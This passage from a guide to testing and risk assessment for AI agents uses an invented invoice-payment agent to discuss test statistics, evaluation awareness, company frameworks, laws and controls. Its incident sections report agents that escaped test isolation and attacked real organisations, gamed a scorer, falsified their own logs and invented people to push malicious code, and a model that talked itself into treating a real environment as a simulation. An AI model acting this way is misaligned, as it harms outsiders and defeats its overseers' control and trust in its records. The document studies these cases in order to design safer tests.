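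Like refusal tests, tests of agents also have to check that the agent still does its job. In the same experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked many attacks by discarding suspicious documents, but under one attack the agent it protected finished only 16% of its real tasks.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent processes 300 test invoices without a wrong payment. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out failure rates above about 1% but is compatible with any lower rate.

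When every run is clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%. At 10,000 invoices a month, that result is consistent with up to 100 wrong payments a month. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

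The rule applies only if the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running one invoice 300 times shows how much the agent's results vary on that invoice, but not how it handles other layouts. Running 60 invoices five times each also gives weaker evidence than running 300 different invoices once. Testing 300 rewordings of one attack may provide little more evidence than a single test of that technique.

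Even a perfect random sample can set an upper limit only on the rate of accidents, because attackers do not pick invoices at random. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on the model in 129 browser scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate in scenarios like those. "Solved" is too strong, because that limit does not cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, and the same model had a rate above zero in the Gray Swan test.

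A defensible conclusion is specific about the version, the tools and the kind of task: "With this model, these permissions and ordinary euro invoices, the agent made no wrong payment in 300 runs, so its error rate is probably below 1%." The manufacturer should report the results of deliberate attacks separately, along with the number of attempts each attacker had.

### Models that recognise a test

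Testing assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If a model can detect tests, a passing result may show only how it behaves when it detects one.

Suppose the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 240 of the 300 runs. The other 60 clean runs put the upper limit on the error rate at 3/60, or 5%, which means up to 500 wrong payments a month instead of 100. Some of those 60 runs may be uninformative too, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

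Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may take risks if it thinks nothing is real. The clearest published examples involve models that mistook a real environment for a simulated one. In one of the incidents described below, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, which it was using, but then decided that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

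Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by removing obvious clues. For example, old invoices with changed names and amounts are less obvious than an invoice for exactly €1,000,000 from a supplier called "Test Ltd". Testers can also run the same task with and without a statement that it is an exercise. If the agent behaves differently, they know that its behaviour depends on information about whether the situation is real. If it behaves the same way, they have learned less, because it may have identified both versions as tests.

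### When the test does the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

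Impossible tasks were a major cause of the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already found an answer by cheating but believed an automated scorer would check their method, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

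OpenAI lists looking up solutions online as a main driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for test design because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive to learn about the scorer.

OpenAI had also not applied its production safeguards or its monitoring of the models' reasoning to this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. They fixed part of the problem and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

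Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

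The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, but one incident per model is very weak evidence for a trend.

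The third case comes from AISI, a government tester, whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise on a practice network, with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

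Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total (21%). The tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models never did this, but they had only 44 runs between them.

AISI names causes similar to OpenAI's. The task was hard, and errors in some instructions made it seem impossible to complete within the rules. But in some runs, agents went beyond the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

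The isolation of OpenAI's test environment failed, Anthropic's was missing by mistake, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access. Each incident affected or targeted outsiders. None of the tests used a product exactly as customers get it. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure in these exercises, and found that using ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how to run tests than about how chatbots normally behave.

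### Conditions to meet before a test begins

A test of the invoice agent is much less dangerous than a hacking exercise, but if the testers forget to disconnect the real mailbox, the agent might email 200 suppliers about an invented change of bank account. The table lists conditions, based on the causes of the three incidents, that should be met before anyone starts the agent.

| Condition | What went wrong without it | What the manufacturer can do |
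|---|---|---|
| Testers have tried every connection to the outside themselves | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access | Try to send an email and a payment out of the test system |
| Invented names match nothing real | A model attacked a real company with the fictional target's name | Look up every invented supplier, web address and account number |
| Each task has an acceptable way to finish, including giving up | Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat | Count "referred to a clerk" as a success for an unreadable invoice |
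| The instructions say what is out of bounds | AISI's agents had no rule against deceiving outsiders | List the only addresses that the agent may contact |
| Separate runs cannot share information | Agents passed on methods and accounts | Clear the saved notes between runs, except when testing them |
| Someone watches the run and can stop it | AISI's general security alarm found the problem after the event | Stop the test automatically if the agent contacts an unlisted address |
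| A named person must approve a restart | OpenAI resumed testing after a partial fix | Make the finance manager sign off the repair |

Written rules are not enough by themselves. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only one permitted route to a solution, and they tried hard to get around them. The manufacturer should therefore put its list of addresses in the email software's settings as well as in the instructions.

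Someone also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is a long time in a payment test, so it makes more sense to pause first and investigate afterwards.

These conditions make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't show how it would use the internet, and it may more easily recognise a heavily restricted setting as a test. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each exercise, which seems the right default. If testers leave something out for safety, they should record that the result does not cover it.

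### What outside evaluators can verify

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message activity.

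The investigators also could not run the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would behave differently in other conditions. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators could say whether they thought anything important was missing. Their remit did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's repairs, or the claims in OpenAI's own report, so they did not verify OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold reduction.

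Even the records were not fully reliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying the log of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. The investigators found only obvious small tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. They also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may contain errors they did not catch.

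The published accounts of AISI's and Anthropic's incidents came from the organisations that ran the tests, both of which said they intended to have METR review them. GitHub, the website where AISI's agents approached the software project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules, which independently supports part of AISI's account. Anthropic's case is harder to check from outside because the two affected organisations it had made contact with had not noticed the break-ins.

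METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few buyers could negotiate that access, but the manufacturer can still ask a supplier who chose what its "independent" evaluators looked at, whether they could run the model themselves, and who could change their report before publication.

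## Estimating risk and deciding what is unacceptable

After testing, the manufacturer knows some of the ways its invoice agent can fail and roughly how often. To decide whether that is too often, it still needs an estimate of each risk, a limit to compare it with, and someone entitled to set the limit. All the figures below for the invoice agent are invented.

### What the agent's mistakes cost

The agent handles 120,000 invoices a year. If it pays one in 1,000 wrongly, and each wrong payment costs €2,000 on average, the expected cost is 120,000 × 1/1,000 × €2,000 = €240,000 a year. The expected cost is an average over many years, so the actual cost in any one year may be higher or lower.

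The error rate is the least certain of the three inputs. The 300 error-free test runs ruled out only rates above about 1%, and at 1% the same calculation gives a loss of €2.4 million a year. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 error-free runs to support a claimed rate of one in 1,000. It should also work out what the clerks' mistakes cost, because an agent that loses €240,000 a year is an improvement on clerks who lose €400,000.

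If the mistakes are independent, the agent will make roughly 100 to 140 in most years. But if they all come from one cause, such as an update that makes the model misread one supplier's layout, the manufacturer might have several good years and then hundreds of wrong payments in a week. The average could still be €240,000 a year, but the supplier waiting for that money might go bankrupt. The €240,000 doesn't include the supplier's losses, so the manufacturer has to list them separately.

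### What attackers could cost

Suppose six fraudsters seriously attack the agent every five years (1.2 a year), each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success costs €500,000. If each fraudster tries once, the expected cost is 1.2 × 0.05 × €500,000 = €30,000 a year.

A fraudster who fails can send another invoice. If each invoice independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. This raises the expected cost to about €434,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the mistakes.

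This calculation assumes that a fraudster stops after one success. A fraudster who used all 25 tries would succeed 1.25 times on average, and the expected cost would be €750,000.

It also assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. An agent that always ignores a certain trick will ignore it all 25 times. If repetition never helps, the cost stays at €30,000. In CAISI's hijacking tests, repeating an attack helped, but by less than independence would predict. A fraudster who learns from each failure could do better than the 72% that independence predicts, and if every fraudster eventually succeeded once, the cost would be €600,000.

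The €30,000 average in the manufacturer's spreadsheet also doesn't show how much it could lose in a bad year. In any given year, the manufacturer will lose either nothing or at least €500,000. If fraudsters arrive independently, the chance of at least one successful fraud in a year is about 6% with one try each and 58% with 25 independent tries each.

The size of the loss is the easiest input to change. If each fraudster could get only €10,000 before someone noticed, the cost with 25 independent tries would fall from €434,000 to about €8,700. A cap on single payments would not achieve this by itself, since the agent could split a large payment into smaller ones.

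### Errors in long tasks

Suppose that settling a disputed invoice takes the agent 50 steps, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so there is a 39% chance of at least one error.

The 39% depends on the errors being independent. If they all occur in the same few tasks, such as those with unreadable photographs, as few as 1% of tasks might contain an error. If each error occurs in a different task, the figure could reach 50%. The 99% figure alone can't show where in this range the agent falls, so the manufacturer has to test whole tasks.

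### Comparing the estimates with limits

The manufacturer's board should have set its limits before the tests.

| Limit | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost at most €100,000 a year | €240,000 | Unacceptable |
| At most a 1% chance each year of losing €500,000 or more to fraud | 6% with one try each, 58% with 25 independent tries | Unacceptable |
| At most 5% of disputed invoices contain an error | Between 1% and 50% | Not yet known |

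The risk of fraud exceeds the limit even if each fraudster tries only once, so the manufacturer does not need to determine how independent repeated attempts are. For disputed invoices, the estimated range is too wide to support a decision, so more testing is worth the money. In both cases the range is more useful than a single best guess.

### Where a grid misleads

Many organisations use a risk grid. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores or look up the matching colour on the grid. This is quick, and it may be good enough for everyday accidents.

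The ratings only rank likelihood and severity, so multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the manufacturer rates wrong payments 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity (a product of 10), and fraud 2 and 4 (a product of 8). The grid then puts wrong payments first. That order is correct if each fraudster tries once but wrong if each makes 25 independent tries, and the ratings are the same in both cases. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows more generally that a grid can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

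Past frequency is also a poor basis for rating the likelihood of an attack. Fraudsters look for whatever works against the agent, whereas the chance of a coffee stain doesn't depend on how well the agent copes with stains. If a fraudster posts a successful trick online, a "rare" attack can quickly start happening every week.

Correlated failures are a problem because an organisation fills in its grid one risk at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and each company has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, all 1,000 companies fail together about one year in 100, and none fail in the other years. Each company's grid would look the same in both cases. Barrett and colleagues tell developers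 to look for correlated failures across high-stakes uses, which is sensible because a developer can see all of its customers and a customer usually can't see the others.

Taking the highest score instead of an average, as TrustX does, solves only part of this problem. Liu and colleagues give a system of several agents the risk tier of its highest-risk agent. This prevents harmless agents from lowering the rating of a system that contains a dangerous one, but a system of three medium-risk agents that are dangerous only in combination still gets a medium rating.

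Risk grids work worst for rare catastrophes. Severity ratings stop at 5, so an event that kills a thousand people may get the same rating as one that kills a million. The lowest likelihood rating can also cover both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Multiplying a likelihood of 1 by a severity of 5 then gives a reassuringly low score of 5 out of 25.

Replacing the rating with a tiny probability does not necessarily help either. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong. Suppose an analysis gives a 1 in a million chance of disaster, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the analysis suggests. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so there is little point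 in refining the 1 in a million estimate.

An organisation that keeps its grid should use it only for accidents. It can assess attacks with a calculation like the one above, and list catastrophes separately so that it does not dismiss them for being unlikely.

### Scenario models for severe harm

For a harm that has never happened, assessors can describe the steps that would lead to it and estimate each one. Chin calls this risk pathway modelling and starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin avoids the usual term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, which some AI risks don't involve.

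Chin's pathways don't include probabilities, but they show where probabilities would go. In a simple model, the added harm each year is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, where N is the number of groups that try that year, p₀ and p₁ are a group's chances of success without and with the AI system, and H is the harm from a success. An uplift study measures something related to p₁ − p₀, usually for one part of the work. It doesn't measure N, which would also rise if AI encouraged more groups to try.

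The Forecasting Research Institute published a model with numbers in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They gave separate answers for different conditions. The experts' median answers were:

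| Condition | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| An AI model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second row is five times the first, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so this difference amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. With safeguards, the difference shrinks to 0.1 points, or at least 100 expected deaths a year.

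These figures are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past epidemics. They also depend on a test score being a good sign of danger. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, yet the institute concluded that a model had already reached it by April 2025. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices, which is a weak reason to doubt the jump to 1.5%. Comparing the last two rows is more useful than looking at any single row, because an expert who overestimates the risk of epidemics in general probably does so in both.

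Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in words rather than numbers. Its case about misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developer did not intend) rests on a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Readers need to know what percentages terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" stand for. If they mean 2% and 60%, the remaining chance is 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead, the remaining chance is 2%. Readers should also check whether the claims share a weakness. For example, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, several claims that rest on its tests could be wrong at once.

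### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The largest developers set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. They do not base their decisions mainly on a probability of disaster.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two levels for each. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for High capability before deployment, and for Critical capability during development too. The company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so an assessor should check for a newer version.

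Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

Anthropic's research threshold is unusually specific. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Someone still has to estimate how fast progress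 would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels for the most serious threats. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The extra level is useful because a company that waits for the critical one may have too little time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable as part of its risk assessments.

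Developers use thresholds in place of risk estimates because they can test what a model does before release but can only guess how many terrorists will use it. A threshold also lets a company act before it is certain that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its precautions for its Astra model in August because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. About three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

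Capability is only part of the risk, since the same model is more dangerous with a million anonymous users than with a hundred known ones. A capability threshold also leaves open how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published when OpenAI revised the framework, argues that the document is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. "Sufficiently minimise" the risk could mean reducing the chance of disaster to 1% or to one in a million.

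Anthropic has also moved away from promising a fixed level of safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has instead explained in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. The company argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

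Under the new policy, Anthropic may also rely on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. This approach has a flaw that gets worse as more companies use it. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change little, while the public still faces the full danger. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent the public interest) must also approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major role.

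### Acceptance rules in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The manufacturer with the invoice agent has no duties under this chapter, but the developer of the agent's model may.

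Developers who sign the Code must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, for example by considering whether a harm could spread fast or be hard to reverse. For each risk, they model how it could come about, then estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description, so the Code allows developers to use a grid of probability against severity, which works badly for catastrophes.

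The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote down beforehand. It usually defines tiers of risk for this purpose. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also include risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after the assessment, or the safeguards work less well than expected.

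If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to act. It can add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, delay or withdraw it. It may go ahead only once it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code's requirement is stricter than a company policy that allows benefits or competitors' behaviour to justify any level of risk. But it is weaker than it looks because each developer chooses its own risk tiers, so two developers could both follow the Code and disagree about whether the same risk is acceptable. The Code is also voluntary, although a developer that does not sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

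### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

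- giving expert-level help to make or release a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that was already publicly available in a similar form from somewhere other than an AI model.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different term, "critical harm", and set the threshold at no fewer than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments then brought the Act close to California's law, adopting its term "catastrophic risk" and its figure of more than 50 people. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many summaries still describe the first version, including its figure of 100.

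Companies define these terms differently. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and states that it does not adopt any legal definition. If a model gave expert help with a poisoning that killed 60 people, the poisoning could therefore count as a catastrophe in California but fall far below the harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. An assessor who reads that a company found "no catastrophic risk" has to check which definition the company used.

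The phrase "single incident" may be hard to apply to agents. If criminals used the same flaw to steal €1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be well over $1 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 2,000 separate incidents.

Both laws define which harms a developer has to consider, but neither gives a probability above which the risk is unacceptable. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish how it sets and assesses its own thresholds, so the company again chooses the limit.

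### Should there be numerical limits?

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Aircraft designers must show that each catastrophic failure condition will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the highest risk that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

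A company that sets a numerical limit on risk has to state how much risk it is accepting. "We have sufficiently minimised the risk" is hard to dispute, but anyone can ask why a better chatbot justifies a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. Numerical limits also let outsiders compare companies and add up their risks. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an independent disaster, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 100 of at least one. A limit set in advance is also harder to loosen when a profitable model is ready for release.

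The main objection is that nobody can check whether a developer meets the limit. Aircraft engineers have component failure records and data from an enormous number of flight hours. Suppose a government allows an AI developer to add at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and ten groups attempt one each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in a million. Even the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to reliably detect a doubling in the success rate. A developer that wants to release its model will be tempted to choose assumptions that put its estimate within the limit.

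Numbers can also make guesses look like measurements. The figure of 1.2 attackers a year was invented, so no evidence supports the three-digit precision of the resulting cost, "about €434,000". A company might then work on the estimate instead of the safeguards.

These objections are strong against a rule that lets a developer sell a model whenever its estimated risk is low enough, but weaker against using risk estimates to decide where capability thresholds should be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that a company should first state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. An error in the estimate still matters, but critics can see and dispute it. A threshold chosen without an estimate also contains a judgement about acceptable risk, but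 nobody outside the company can examine that judgement.

The invoice agent doesn't need this compromise because the manufacturer can count its wrong payments. The manufacturer should set a numerical limit on them and check the count against it every month.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. A provisional limit with a fixed review date is a reasonable answer to both problems. The limit can be set in broad bands, such as "below 1 in 10,000 a year", since the evidence will not support anything finer. If even a broad band is impossible, organisations can still follow the NIST framework. Barrett and colleagues quote it as recommending that, when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment stop safely until the organisation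 can manage them.

### Who should set the limits?

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves what risk is unacceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in 8 of the 12 company policies it compared. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, but the company has since made its commitment to halt conditional on what competitors do.

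How dangerous a model is and how much danger the public should accept are separate questions. Developers know their models best, so their engineers are well placed to estimate the danger. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable, and their employers profit when more risk is allowed. A government that wrote technical thresholds into law, however, might find them out of date within months.

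The developers partly agree. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither statement commits the company to accept a limit it dislikes. Critics quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* say that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have made it very hard for the US government to block a dangerous system.

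For catastrophic harms, elected governments should set the acceptable level of risk, because many of the people who would die never used the product. A technical regulator can turn that level into capability thresholds and update them, and developers can supply the evidence without judging it. Countries would need similar limits, or developers could move to the most lenient country. Until such a regulator exists, the best substitute is an outside reviewer who can publish disagreements.

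The manufacturer's board can decide how much of the company's own money to risk on the invoice agent, but it has less right to decide for its suppliers. Before it accepts a limit on late or missing payments, it should ask a few of the smallest suppliers how long they could manage without the money. If they could manage for only two weeks, an error that takes a month to correct is unacceptable, even if it adds almost nothing to the €240,000.

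## Choosing controls and checking that they work

The invoice agent exceeds the board's limits on fraud and on the cost of mistakes, so the manufacturer has to reduce those risks or stop using the agent. A control reduces a risk by making a harm less likely or less severe, but a control that catches mistakes caused by coffee stains may not reduce fraud.

### Matching controls to the routes to harm

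| Control | Accident | Misuse by a clerk | Attack from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Little effect, since a misread total looks normal | Some effect, if the request looks suspicious | Some effect, mainly on known tricks |
| Least privilege | Limits what a mistake can touch | Stops the clerk borrowing access through the agent | Stops the attacker borrowing access through the agent |
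| Spending and rate limits | Limit the loss | Limit the loss, if the clerk cannot change them | Limit the loss |
| Approval before an action | Catches obvious errors | Works only if somebody else approves | Catches some forgeries |
| Reversible actions | Work well if someone notices in time | Work less well, because the clerk will keep quiet | Work briefly, because thieves move money fast |
| Isolation | Stops a failure spreading | Little effect, since the clerk works inside | Closes routes that the job doesn't need |
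| Staged release | Reveals common errors while little is at stake | Little effect | Little effect, because attackers can wait |

Koch recommends enforcing a rule with automatic software checks when the rule is clear, the software can access the relevant facts before the action, and a mistake would be hard to undo. The rule "Never pay an account that no employee has verified" meets all three conditions.

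### Refusals and filters

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs, so it can block a request the model would have accepted.

Filters have to cover everything the model reads. For the invoice agent, that means emails, attachments, pictures and saved notes. A voice assistant would also need a filter on speech. Software can extract the words from a picture and pass them to a text filter, but it may read the picture differently from the model. The text filter also misses harms that depend on what the picture shows, as with the two bottles of cleaning fluid. A multimodal system therefore needs at least one filter that checks the text and picture together. ASD and its partners recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves, including the agent's calls to its tools, but they expect input controls only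 to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

Koch cites a study, *ToolSafe*, in which checks on each step reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average. If a filter did equally well for the invoice agent, it would cut a fraudster's chance of success from 5% per invoice to 1.75%. A fraudster who made 25 independent tries would still have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 72% without the filter. The expected loss would fall by only about half, from €434,000 a year to €214,000.

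Filters also block honest work. If one wrongly stops 2% of the agent's 10,000 monthly invoices, clerks have to deal with 200 by hand.

A second AI model can act as the filter. ASD suggests a second agent that compares new tasks with the organisation's policy, and the Berkeley Agentic AI Profile suggests "guardian agents" for lower-stakes work. But in *WebGuard*, another study that Koch cites, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. A second model may also follow the same planted instruction if it reads the same email. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by giving the second model only the supplier, amount and account number.

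### Least privilege

The agent's description includes permission to edit suppliers' bank details, which the agent could do without. If the manufacturer removes that permission, an email about a "new account" can still fool the model, but the accounting software will refuse the change. A clerk then makes each real change after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

ASD also suggests splitting the work between agents with separate roles. One agent could read invoices but not pay them. It would pass a supplier number and an amount to a second agent, which would make the payment without reading the supplier's email or anything else from outside. This applies David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop when it handles a stranger's text. It would not stop a convincing false invoice, because the amount passed to the paying agent would itself be false.

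NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on agent identity, warns that agents given broad instructions may try many paths to their goal and find forgotten credentials that give them more access. Restricting the agent's own account is therefore not enough if a shared file contains an old administrator password.

Koch argues that filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if its access is too broad. That seems right for the invoice agent, because a filter has to recognise each new trick, whereas an agent without permission to make the change cannot make it however the request is worded.

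### Spending and rate limits

The estimate of €434,000 a year assumed 1.2 persistent fraudsters, each with a 72.3% chance of getting €500,000. If the manufacturer caps payments at €10,000 and each success yields one payment, the expected loss falls to about €8,700 a year (1.2 × 0.723 × €10,000).

The cap makes each fraud smaller but no less likely. The chance of at least one successful fraud in a year is still 58%.

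The saving also disappears if one success yields many payments. Ten payments would bring the expected loss to about €87,000, and fifty would bring it back to €434,000. The manufacturer therefore needs to limit the total paid to any account in the first month after somebody adds or changes it, to €10,000 for example. During that month, a person would have to pay honest suppliers whose bills exceed the limit.

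The bank or the payment software should enforce these limits, because an agent may exceed a limit that appears only in its instructions. The agent must not be able to raise the limits.

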